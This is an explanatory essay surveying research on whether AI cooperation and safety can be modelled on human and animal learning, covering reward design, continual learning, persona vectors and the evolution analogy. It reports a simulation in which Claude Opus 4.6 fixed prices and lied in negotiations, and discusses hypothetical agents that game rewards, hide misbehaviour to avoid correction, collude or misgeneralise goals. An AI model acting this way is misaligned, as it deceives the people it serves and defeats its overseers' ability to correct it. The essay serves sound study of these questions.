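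The last ability involves institutions, which Dafoe and colleagues define broadly as sets of rules that structure behaviour. They range from the custom of driving on one side of the road to courts and constitutions. Institutions can change the payoffs of a game or link one game to the next. For example, if the same two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely, each can use tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. With the payoffs above, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to keep cooperating if the discount factor γ is above one third.

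Learning cooperation from human data and from other agents doesn't require a brain-like machine, but it doesn't make a machine kind. Dafoe and colleagues warn that the abilities useful for cooperation are closely related to those useful for coercion. For example, the ability to make believable promises also lets an agent make believable threats.

### Adding envy and guilt to the reward

An agent also needs a reason to use these abilities. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took one from behavioural economics. In many experiments, people act as though they dislike unequal outcomes, and the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had put this into a formula. Player *i*, one of N players, receives a payoff rᵢ but experiences it as

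Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α / (N − 1)) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β / (N − 1)) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Each sum covers all the other players *j*. The first subtracts an amount for every player ahead of *i*, and the second for every player behind. Hughes and colleagues describe these terms as crude models of envy and guilt. The constants α and β set their strength.

In the public goods game described earlier, when three of the four players contribute, the free-rider ends with 25 tokens and the others with 15. He is 10 tokens ahead of each of them, so under the formula his 25 tokens are worth only 25 − 10β to him. Had he contributed, everyone would have had 20, so he does better by contributing if β is above 0.5. But guilt gives nobody a reason to contribute alone. A lone contributor ends with 5 tokens while the others have 15, so she feels envy rather than guilt.

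Hughes and colleagues tested whether the same motives would help agents that learn by trial and error in simple video games. Because rewards in these games arrive at different times, they gave each agent a running score in which older rewards gradually fade, and applied the formula to those scores. They trained groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, the agents collect apples from a field, but the apples stop growing if waste fills a distant river, so some agent has to leave the field to clean it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, and an area picked bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50.

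Ordinary self-interested agents did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where groups of five guilty agents settled into having two members regularly clean the river. Envy worked best in Harvest, where one envious agent could keep the orchard alive by fining those who picked too much. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, probably because a fine for picking apples doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

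Timing mattered because the harm from overpicking comes long after the reward, and learning algorithms struggle to connect events so far apart. Envy and guilt act immediately and so serve as an early warning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these extra rewards, the benefit disappeared.

The cooperation had serious weaknesses. In Harvest, the group lost a huge amount to fines. In Cleanup, guilt supported cooperation only when a large share of the group was prone to it, because selfish agents could exploit the guilt-prone ones. The agents could also see everyone's running score, which few real partners would reveal.

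The experiment supports part of the case against copying the brain, because a formula from economics changed the agents' behaviour without anyone having to find the neurons behind the motive it describes. But Hughes and colleagues wrote that motive into the reward, much as Byrnes would like to do with sympathy, rather than having the agents learn it from practice. The agents that had only practice and their own rewards failed.

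### Conduct without shared values

Joel Leibo, one of the leaders of that experiment, has since helped to develop a theory that doesn't use rewards. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) suggest that people mostly decide what to do by completing patterns, as a language model does. In their theory, a person chooses an action by answering three questions borrowed from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does a person like me do in a situation like this?

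For example, suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. But if she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will most likely eat the banana. The memory changes the pattern, which leads to a different action without her having to calculate how much reward Bob's gratitude would bring.

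Much of what people do in such situations follows conventions. A convention, in this theory, is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent, and not because it works better than the alternatives. People say "hello" when they answer the phone, but another word would do. Leibo and colleagues turn this into a test. Take an agent with memory *m* that responds to an observation *o* with action *a*. Edit its memory so that, wherever anyone did *a* in that situation, they now did *a′* instead, and call the edited memory *m′*. The agent is sensitive to convention if

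p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m) and p(a | o, m′) < p(a′ | o, m′)

The edit must make the old action less likely than it was before and less likely than the new one. An agent that remembered everyone answering the phone with "duck duck duck" would start saying it too.

Precedent alone can't stop people from doing something they strongly want to do. Leibo and colleagues therefore add sanctions, which are words or actions that express approval or disapproval. Sanctioning also follows conventions, since people learn from others what to disapprove of and how strongly. When a pattern of sanctioning is conventional across much of a society, the behaviour it encourages is a norm. This explains how norms can restrain free-riders, and why people who are never tempted to break a particular norm still help to enforce it.

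Leibo and colleagues think societies contain fundamental disagreements and survive because they have ways of managing conflict, such as courts, legislatures and good manners. They reject the idea that a society rests on a deep common objective that its members would discover if they thought for long enough. If so, engineers have to build machines that learn what is appropriate in each setting, but they don't have to find the true goal of humanity and install it. What is appropriate may differ, for example, between a comedy club and a kindergarten.

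Leibo and colleagues think language models have already made this easier. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot was supposed to throw away sweet wrappers but keep a mobile phone someone had left behind. That looked hard in 2016 because a designer would have had to put every such distinction into a reward function. A language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to somebody, and its user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

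Leibo and colleagues accept that, under their theory, what a community finds appropriate may be wrong, as it was in societies that practised slavery. An agent that learned its conduct entirely from precedent and sanctions would have fitted into those societies too. The theory is more of a framework than a finding. They don't claim that it describes how people are, and want others to judge it by its usefulness.

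### Imitation without the motive

One objection is that a model trained this way only looks cooperative. People help one another because they feel sympathy or care what others think of them. A language model produces the words of someone with those motives but, like an actor, may not have them. If it doesn't, its cooperation could fail in situations its training didn't cover.

Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They describe a popular picture in which the language model is a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the friendly Assistant as a mask and has its own purposes. At the other extreme is a picture in which the model resembles an operating system, and only the characters it runs have goals. They don't know which picture is more accurate, and they also describe a possibility in between. If developers trained a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could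 learn to play a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, no character lies, but the user is still deceived. Similarly, a system could be uncooperative even if every character it played was sincere.

Research on what happens inside the models provides the best reply. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity in a network that control its character traits. Marks and colleagues cite related work on patterns for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm. These patterns are active when the model reads about people with those traits. When researchers artificially strengthen one, the Assistant begins to show that trait. Another group found a pattern that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. It was present before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional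 people. So the model's good manners do have causes inside it, which it formed by learning about human beings.

This answers the claim that nothing inside the model corresponds to what it says, but it is weaker evidence that the conduct will last. The experiments mostly tested traits of style or vice, and none tested a willingness to give something up for somebody else. Some conversations, including emotional ones, can also push a model away from its usual character. Marks and colleagues add that researchers may currently be able to read only the patterns that come from human text, and may miss any new ones that post-training creates. They expect that much heavier post-training could create goals that don't belong to any character.

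Leibo and colleagues' theory suggests a bolder reply, that the objection rests on a mistaken view of people. If people also behave well mainly by completing learned patterns, a good imitation copies the cause of good behaviour as well as its appearance. Byrnes would deny the premise, because he thinks inborn rewards give people their reasons to follow the patterns. Even if the premise is right, people feel others' approval and disapproval all their lives and adjust, whereas a language model, as Karpathy notes, starts up each time from the same fixed weights. A rebuke has no effect beyond the conversation unless the model has a lasting memory or its developers retrain it.

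It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks a motive to cooperate or is playing a badly chosen character. In a simulation, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Someone who thinks a model's humanlike character hides an alien mind could take this as evidence for that view. Alternatively, the model may have been imitating the ruthless traders who appear throughout human writing, because it had been told to maximise profit. On that reading, it had learned well from people, but its developers had failed to rule out the wrong lesson.

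## The case that current systems lack the way animals learn

People keep learning from how others respond to them, while a language model learns only when its developers retrain it. Some researchers think this difference explains most of what machines still lack, and that a larger model trained on more text would have the same fault.

Dupoux and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. They say that adding training data can't remove distribution shift, because real life keeps changing and always contains cases that no dataset includes. Animals cope by learning from whatever they encounter. In AI, engineers do much of that work for the machine. They choose and clean the data, decide the order of training, and check the results, and they have to do it again when conditions change.

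### Watching and doing

Dupoux and colleagues give the example of a toddler with a new toy. Suppose the toy is a box with a lever that makes a rabbit pop up. The toddler may try things at random, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or pause and imagine what the toy could do.

While she watches another child play with the box, she is using what Dupoux and colleagues call System A, or learning by observation. Its objective is to find the weights θ that give

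θ* = arg min E[ L(f(u; θ), v) ]

Here *u* is the part of an experience that the learner receives, and *v* is the part it has to predict. The network *f* makes the prediction, L measures the error, and E averages it over all the data. For the toddler, *u* might be a hand pressing the lever and *v* the rabbit. Pretraining a language model is the same kind of learning, with *u* as the text so far and *v* as the next piece.

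When she presses the lever herself, she is using System B, or learning by action. Its objective is the one given earlier for reinforcement learning, to maximise the expected reward J(π). Each action, and the state that follows it, come from

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The toddler chooses an action *a* according to her current policy π. The box's response depends on P, the rules of its world, which she doesn't know. If she likes the rabbit, she changes her policy to see more of it. Babies learn to walk in much the same way. They roll and crawl before they manage a few wobbly steps, rather than starting by copying how adults move.

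Each system has weaknesses that the other can reduce. Suppose the other child always shouts as he presses the lever. The toddler can't tell from watching alone whether the lever or the shout brings up the rabbit. System B lets her find out by pressing the lever in silence. Acting also lets her choose what to observe, as even newborns do when they turn towards faces and speech. Whatever she does for her own purposes also gives System A more to learn from.

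System B has far too many possible movements to try. System A helps by reducing sights and sensations to a few useful categories, such as "lever" and "press". It also learns what usually follows what, so the learner can plan a move before making it. Its prediction errors can also serve as a reward, which would make the learner curious about anything surprising. MuZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned an internal simulation of Go and of video games that was good enough to plan with. But researchers have made only limited use of curiosity rewards in robots.

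Imitation requires both systems at once. The toddler sees the other child's arm from the outside and has to work out which commands to send to her own arm, which is a different size. Roboticists usually avoid this problem by having a person operate the robot remotely while it records the movements. This is slow, and it limits how many skills a robot can acquire.

### Deciding when to learn what

The toddler needs a way to decide when to watch and when to press the lever, which Dupoux and colleagues call System M, for meta-control. It monitors a few simple signals, such as surprise, uncertainty, tiredness and pain, and uses them to connect or disconnect the other two systems and a memory of past events. For example, it might send her to watch a friend after several failed attempts. During sleep, it would shut off her senses and muscles and replay the day's events. The signals can be crude.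 For instance, an infant's preference for faces may just be a preference for a dark T shape on a white background.

System M itself would be fixed from birth. Dupoux and colleagues admit that this may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school. But they argue that a fixed System M could still direct a child's attention to a teacher, which could make much else possible.

It is hard to see how such a learner could get started. System A needs the data that System B collects, System B needs the categories that System A forms, and System M needs reliable signals from both. Animals start with a brain that evolution has already organised, so Dupoux and colleagues propose to imitate evolution as well:

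φ* = arg min F(A₀ … Aₖ, B₀ … Bₖ)

where (A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ) and (Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, Env)

The parameters φ serve as a genome, specifying System M and the starting state of A and B. During its life, the agent updates A and B by interacting with its environment, Env. At the end, a fitness function F scores the agent's performance (lower is better), and an outer process adjusts φ for the next generation. People would write only the fitness function and the environments.

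The outer process would need an enormous amount of computation because each simulated life gives it only one data point. A million lives with a million experiences each would total a trillion experiences. The simulations would also have to be realistic and run much faster than real time. Dupoux and colleagues call their architecture a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. Nobody has built the architecture yet, so their evidence that machines lack something comes from comparing them with children.

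### Skills too recent to inherit

However, a child may learn quickly because evolution has already supplied most of what she needs to know. If so, machines would need the same knowledge but wouldn't need to learn differently.

Sutskever's main argument in Patel's interview is a reply to this. He accepts that inheritance explains a lot about sight, hearing and movement. He says that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He concludes that people have a better method of learning than current systems, as well as a better start.

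Patel points out that models already do better than the average person at mathematics and code. Sutskever's argument is about how they learned to do so. He compares a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice with another who does very well after only 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever likens current models to the first student, but with far more practice. His argument could therefore still hold if a machine outperformed every mathematician, provided it needed vastly more practice than they did and the skill didn't help it with anything else.

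Although the argument rules out inherited algebra, people may have inherited abilities that make algebra easier. A pupil who solves an equation uses memory, spatial imagination and the ability to follow a teacher, all of which are much older than mathematics. Sutskever thinks people's advantage is "some fundamental thing" rather than a complicated stock of prior knowledge. People's ability to learn recently invented skills makes his view more likely, but it doesn't establish how simple the inheritance is.

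Sutskever's other example is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. Nobody scores each turn she makes, yet she can tell at once when she has taken a corner badly. He attributes this to her value function, which he thinks emotions help to shape. A reasoning model may take thousands of steps towards an answer and receive a grade only at the end. In the simplest method of training, that one grade applies to every step. A good value function could signal after a thousand steps that an approach was hopeless, and the model could learn straight away not to choose it in similar cases.

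But he does not think a better value function would close the gap. He says a system without one can still do the same things, only more slowly. He thinks poor generalisation is the more basic fault, and doubts that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge them. He also accepts that human neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make human learning harder to reproduce.

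### Learning from one's own life

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is more dismissive of language models. He tells Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025) that they predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to predict what will happen. An agent that predicts the lever will raise the rabbit can press it to test the prediction, but a language model doesn't change when it gets an unexpected reply in a conversation. Sutton also thinks intelligence requires a goal, and he doesn't count predicting the next word as one because the prediction has no effect on the world.

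Sutton's alternative is an agent that learns throughout its life. It has a policy, a value function, a way of perceiving its current situation, and a model that predicts the results of its actions. Patel doubts that a reward, which is a single number, could teach an agent everything a new employee picks up about clients and colleagues. Sutton answers that the reward is only a small part of what the agent learns from, because it can use everything it senses to improve its model of the world.

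Sutton also thinks that no amount of preparation will be enough, for a general reason he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains so many other agents. An agent's prior knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls it a big mistake to rely on synthetic data, or computer-generated training examples. Javed, who founded Oak Lab with him, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. Engineers would have to work out how to fly by echo before they could generate useful data for it.

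The interviewer objects that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators, with good results. Javed replies that large teams of engineers had to fix those simulators whenever they failed to match the road. He would rather have the agent build a simulator from its own experience and correct it as it goes. The reliance on human engineering is also a problem for Dupoux and colleagues, because their imitation of evolution depends on simulated environments that people would have to write.

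Sutton also disagrees with them about imitation. He says it isn't a basic way for animals to learn, since nobody shows a baby how to move her eyes, and squirrels learn about the world without going to school. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on Arctic seal hunting, which involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepts the example but considers such copying a small addition to prediction and trial and error. That addition could matter a great deal for a cooperative machine. Dupoux and colleagues count learning social norms among the forms of social learning found only in people, so even a full understanding of how squirrels learn might not explain it.

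In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) questions how different animal and machine learning are. Sutton says supervised learning, in which a learner compares its answers with correct ones, doesn't happen in nature. Rothschild agrees if that means learning from labelled examples, but argues that a learner can get corrections without a teacher. A toddler, for instance, can predict a rabbit and then see whether one appears. Rothschild finds the same gradual correction of errors behind language models and game-playing programs, and suggests that brains may use it too. He acknowledges that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters and make mistakes people don't. If he is right, machines may already have an important part of animal learning, and mainly lack the opportunity to keep applying it to their own experience.

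### Does pretraining do the work of evolution?

It might be fairer to compare a child with a pretrained model, since pretraining could make up for the evolution the model lacks. Such a model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which looks a lot like quick learning.

Sutskever sees some resemblance between pretraining and human learning, and says pretraining is meant to do the job of both evolution and childhood. But he says a fifteen-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, understands what she knows more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He also thinks evolution may have given people something that text does not. He gives the example of a man who lost his emotions and could no longer make decisions, though he says a model might still get the equivalent of emotions from pretraining.

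Evolution selected animals for how they fared over their whole lives, so it favoured those that learned well from experience. Pretraining trains a network to predict text. The network may become good at adapting within a single document, because that improves its predictions, but nothing in the objective favours the ability to keep learning for years.

This doesn't show that a language model is the wrong place to start. Patel asks Sutton why developers couldn't begin with one and then let it learn from experience, as they did with a model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case because the consequences of a step can be calculated, but in the physical world an agent has to discover them. He doesn't object in principle to starting with human knowledge, but he thinks researchers who do so tend to become attached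 to it and then lose to those who rely on learning and computing power. AlphaZero, for example, taught itself Go without human knowledge and surpassed AlphaGo.

Go is a poor guide here, though, because its rules provide a perfect simulator, and Sutton himself says the real world has none. Dupoux and colleagues mention language models that already adapt while in use, but call them minor variations on a rigid system. So pretraining may well be a useful start for a machine that goes on learning. The objection still leaves the claim that pretraining can't replace learning during use.

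### Who writes the reward?

Even if engineers built a machine that learned throughout its life, whether it cooperated would depend on what it was rewarded for. Sutton tells Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. The reward might be winning for a chess player and getting nuts for a squirrel.

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Sutton have proposed a way to choose rewards for an agent that serves people. Byrnes (2025) quotes their plan at length in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The rewards would come from things the agent can measure, such as sales, exam results or energy use. A neural network would choose and combine these measures to suit the user's goal. For someone who wanted to get fitter, it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward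 accordingly.

Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but thinks this plan would make it behave like a sociopath. An agent pursuing a high step count could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and one pursuing good exam results for the user could bribe or threaten the examiner. Using the user's satisfaction to choose between a hundred such measures doesn't help if every one leads to dangerous behaviour.

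Byrnes's deeper objection is that watching people cooperate doesn't make anyone want to. He imagines an observer who sees a man queue for ice cream. She learns that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if she wants some, but this gives her no reason to wait her turn if she could push in. Most people do feel such a reason, and Byrnes attributes it to the inborn social drives he is trying to explain. Language models instead learn to behave well from human text. An agent that learned mainly from rewards would have neither source. It might cooperate in the 95% of cases where that served its interests and betray its partners in the other 5%. Making machines learn as animals do could therefore remove the good conduct they have now.

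Silver answers, in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, that the agent would notice when people were unhappy and change its behaviour. Byrnes replies that it could also score well by forcing people to look happy. Developers could switch off an agent that did this and correct its reward, as they do with such faults today. But Byrnes expects this fix to stop working once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide what it is doing.

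One reader of the post suggested that developers may have to solve this kind of cheating before systems can become extremely capable, in which case they would solve it in time. Byrnes expects companies to train away the obvious lies and cheating with current methods, while the underlying problem remains. He accepts that lifelong learning offers some protection. When the agent tries something new, the reward corrects its expectations, so unfamiliar situations soon become familiar, but this correction comes too late if the action can't be undone.

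Sutskever says AI is hard to align partly because a system's grasp of human values and its ability to pursue them are both fragile. He asks whether both are cases of unreliable generalisation. If they are, an advance that let a machine learn to drive in ten hours might also let it learn what people value from a few examples and keep to those values in new situations. He adds that nobody can yet say what would happen if machines generalised much better.

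Better generalisation would answer only part of Byrnes's objection. A machine could understand that people hate being threatened and still threaten them if that was rewarding. Byrnes also sees a risk in the human value function, which Sutskever admires for its robustness. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though their brains would find the drug rewarding. This is sensible for the person, but someone who had designed the reward would see a learner that has started to resist it.

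Dupoux and colleagues' proposal has the same difficulty at the level of the fitness function, which someone has to write. They point out that evolution selected animals for reproduction, but that animals pursue substitutes such as play and sometimes become addicted or harm themselves. Artificial learners could go wrong in similar ways. Dupoux and colleagues suggest auditing such machines and giving people a way to intervene in System M. That might stop a dangerous agent, but it wouldn't make agents considerate. If the fitness function measured only competence, agents would have reason to cooperate only where it made them more competent.

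Byrnes thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, because many people are both capable and kind. He can't write it himself and knows of no one who can. The most promising model he has found is the set of human drives that he hopes to trace in the brain.

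## The case that people are a poor model of a safe agent

Sceptics think that even if scientists traced the drives Byrnes hopes to find, and engineers built a machine with human motives, it could still be dangerous. Some point to how badly people already behave. Others worry about how people would behave with far more power or in a much stranger world.

### War, favouritism and gullibility

The simplest argument starts from the historical record. People fight wars, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. A machine that faithfully copied people would have the same tendencies, and they would make it dangerous.

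Mineault and colleagues accept this. They write that people favour those who share their family, politics, gender or race, and that mental shortcuts leave human judgement open to manipulation. Copying one exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would raise hard questions about identity and values. Identical twins share their genes but can lead very different lives, and a copy of a good person could likewise go wrong if it had different experiences, or if the engineers missed some physical detail.

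Mineault and colleagues' answer is to copy human traits selectively. Engineers would copy robust perception, the capacity for cooperation, and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe and want, and try to leave out the known faults. Mineault and colleagues think this is most straightforward when engineers copy a goal or an algorithm, because they can choose what to include. If engineers simulated every neuron, they would copy the faults too and have to find them afterwards. Methods for looking inside AI systems might help with that, but Mineault and colleagues call the idea speculative.

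Selective copying works only if the good traits can be separated from the bad ones. That seems likely for perception, since seeing well doesn't require prejudice. Cooperation is harder to separate from bad traits. In Byrnes's theory, compassion and spite come from the same circuit. Engineers might remove the spite by making the machine treat everyone as a friend, but it could then be easy to exploit. Some wariness of outsiders may help sustain human cooperation, and nobody knows how much of it engineers could remove before cooperation suffered.

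The engineers would also need to tell good traits from bad, and they would have to rely on human judgement to do it. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, write that humanity's moral record suggests that aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They discuss evolutionary debunking arguments, according to which natural selection shaped some human values in a way that makes them untrustworthy. For example, people may care more about relatives than strangers because this helped to spread their genes, whether or not relatives really matter more. A conscientious engineer could mistake such a bias for a virtue and preserve it. Dale and Saad acknowledge that it isn't obvious what AI should be aligned with instead.

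A list of human faults doesn't show that any other model would be safer. Most people never kill anyone, and most strangers who meet do each other no harm. A machine with ordinary human faults might be tolerable if it had no more power than an ordinary person.

### Good behaviour among equals

The second argument is that the machine might have much more power than a person. People behave well partly because others can resist them, punish them or leave. A far more powerful agent would not face those checks, so it could behave much worse than a person even if engineers had copied that person's motives perfectly.

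In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, cooperation pays because the other player can retaliate. But if one player is strong enough to force the other to cooperate every time, he gets 1.5 points per round by defecting and only 1 by cooperating, however much he cares about the future.

Sceptics often point to the way people treat animals, which can't organise or retaliate. They also doubt that someone who grew up able to win any dispute by destroying the other side would learn to care about anybody else's interests. Indifference can also cause great harm. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs didn't care about people at all and used the world's resources for their own ends, people would tend to die as a side effect.

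Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the social norms and institutions that constrain people do not yet constrain AI systems, whose speed and scale also make them hard to supervise.

However, people do sometimes care about those who can't resist them. Parents look after babies, vegans refuse to eat animals, and in some experiments people give money away anonymously. Engineers could try to find out what makes the kindest people kind, rather than copy the average person. Supporters of this approach compare it to the study of flight. No bird can lift a ton, but the principles that keep birds in the air also work for aircraft that can. They argue that until somebody understands how people come to care about animals, nobody can say whether the same process would work in a much more powerful mind.

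Sceptics therefore need to show that outside checks are the main reason people behave well, and the treatment of animals is only indirect evidence of that. Their opponents also lack direct evidence, because the kind people they cite have all lived among equals, usually in societies that approve of kindness, and nobody has observed a person with the sort of power at issue. One could try to restore the checks by building several machines of similar strength, but the machines might not restrain one another for people's benefit, and they could collude.

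### Values in an unfamiliar world

The third argument would apply even to a kind person who had no wish for power. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Wei Dai applies two familiar worries about machines to people: distribution shift and inputs designed to mislead. He sees no reason to think that whatever determines what people value is free of these problems. Advanced AI would probably put people in many conditions they have never met, and human values could fail there, whether they belonged to a person or to a copy. Dai warns that even an AI aligned with people could corrupt their values by accident.

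The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a person as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands". By this description, people are considered safe only because they have passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

In Dai's example of an unfamiliar input, someone playing a game on a powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first helps if he never plans to resume it, and whether it matters that identical creatures are living in other copies. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, because that might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. People's feelings about killing developed around humans and animals, which nobody could save or duplicate, so those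 feelings may be a poor guide here.

One objection is that instinct protects people from their own reasoning. A man whose grand theory of society implies he should kill a whole class of people may refuse because it feels wrong. Dai replied that instincts also come from a narrow range of experience, though he later suggested that instinct and reflection should act as checks on each other. If so, engineers who copied only one of them would lose a safeguard.

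Dai has proposed a remedy: an AI would aim at what people would conclude in ideal conditions. These might, for example, be simulated people living in a safe and familiar place with others for company. Running the simulation would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would learn from real people in the meantime. If real people's values became corrupted, the AI might by then be able to work out the ideal conclusions for itself. But the simulated people, having led sheltered lives, might judge badly in situations they had never faced. Perhaps they could choose to have the relevant experiences once they felt ready.

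Dai's argument is weakest in its comparison between neural networks and human values. If Sutskever is right about emotions, for example, they have stayed useful through a large change in conditions. The lack of a reason to expect robust values also isn't evidence that they will fail. The problem extends beyond copies of people, because an AI that gets its goals from human instructions, ratings or writing depends on the same values. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has reason to worry about nearly every current approach to alignment.

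### The dispute over evolution

All three arguments assume that engineers have managed to copy human traits. Yudkowsky and Soares question whether training could give a machine the intended motives, arguing in the *Resources for Chapter 4* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that "You Don't Get What You Train For".

People who make this case mainly cite human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, including copies carried by relatives. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness. Yet people invented contraception. In an early essay in the collection Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky remarks that human brains make sex pleasurable whether or not it could produce a child.

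Yudkowsky and Soares start from the premise that selection for fitness produced people who want things that once correlated with fitness, such as sex, and who still pursue them when they no longer lead to children. They also assume that training a neural network is similar in the relevant respects. They conclude that a machine trained to treat people well may end up wanting something else that correlated with good treatment during training, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation.

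One objection is that many people do want children, so an AI might also keep some concern for what its developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this in *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online supplement to their book. They consider an AI that takes almost all the resources in the universe for something pointless and perhaps keeps a few people on a small reserve. They expect an outcome far worse than this, and say that building such an AI would be a very bad plan even if it cared about people a tiny amount.

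*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* challenges the first premise. It argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure, because it led to so many more people. It also argues that if intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, there should be traces of earlier ones that died out, and there are none. But a large population shows only that people's desires led to reproduction in past conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what happens when conditions change, and birth rates in many countries have fallen below the level needed to keep the population steady.

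### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, disputes the second premise in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*. He points out that evolution shaped people's values only indirectly, by selecting genes that build a learning process and a set of rewards. Each person's values then develop from these and from experience. Training changes the connections in a network directly, much as learning changes a brain. Pope therefore thinks we should predict an AI's values by looking at how individual people acquire theirs. There are also billions of people to study, whereas the human species evolved only once.

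Pope adds that evolution could hardly have made people care about genetic fitness, because their ancestors had no concept of it. In a message Pope quotes, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, explains that if rewards strengthen the thoughts that led to them, a person who never thinks about genetic fitness can't come to value it. Everyone learns early on what a person or a lollipop is, so these are much easier to value. Language models already have some grasp of kindness and honesty from human text, which suggests that developers are better placed than evolution was to instil these values. But training might still reward thoughts about, say, the rater's approval instead of thoughts about kindness.

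Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also disputes what contraception shows. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as the behaviour of a system that evolution trained in one environment and then used in another. Pope says that people alive today never trained in the ancestral environment. They are new learners who have much the same inborn equipment as their ancestors but grew up with modern experiences. On his account, contraception shows the unsurprising fact that two groups with different training behave differently, not what a trained system will do in unfamiliar conditions.

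The title of Pope's essay refers to a related fear, called the sharp left turn, that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Human abilities also appear to have grown very fast by evolutionary standards, which Pope attributes to culture. If a brain makes two small updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, and before culture all of that learning was lost when the person died. If people pass on even one part in 10,000, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, so he doesn't expect a comparable leap. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly in other ways, such as by doing AI research.

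Pope concludes that forecasters shouldn't use evolution as evidence about the pace of AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly all arguments from comparable cases, since the mechanisms are rarely the same. This is a fair complaint about Pope's strongest wording, but it doesn't show that training resembles natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares need for their comparison to be strong evidence. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues more simply that evolution can be set aside because researchers can now observe directly how trained systems behave in new conditions. Such observations are better evidence about current systems, though they may not settle how systems that are much more powerful would behave.

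Pope and Turner argue that training an AI is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. Even if they are right, their argument still depends on human learning producing care for others reliably, and in a way that engineers can reproduce. Byrnes agrees with the comparison but finds it much less reassuring than they do, because a machine without a child's inborn social rewards might not come to care about anyone.

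Pope says that human learning isn't very informative about AI, though it is more informative than evolution. He also accepts that people don't simply pursue what their brains reward. For example, most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone they loved. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to keep caring about the same things, but only if training has taught it to care about the right ones.

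Pope thinks that affections such as a love of dogs would probably survive a great increase in power. He argues that someone who loves dogs would be very unlikely to wipe them out after gaining enormous influence over the future, although he adds that many people would harm themselves by recklessly modifying their own minds. The example partly answers the argument from unequal power, but keeping dogs in existence is a low standard. People who love dogs have bred some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

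## Is human cooperation inborn or held up by institutions?

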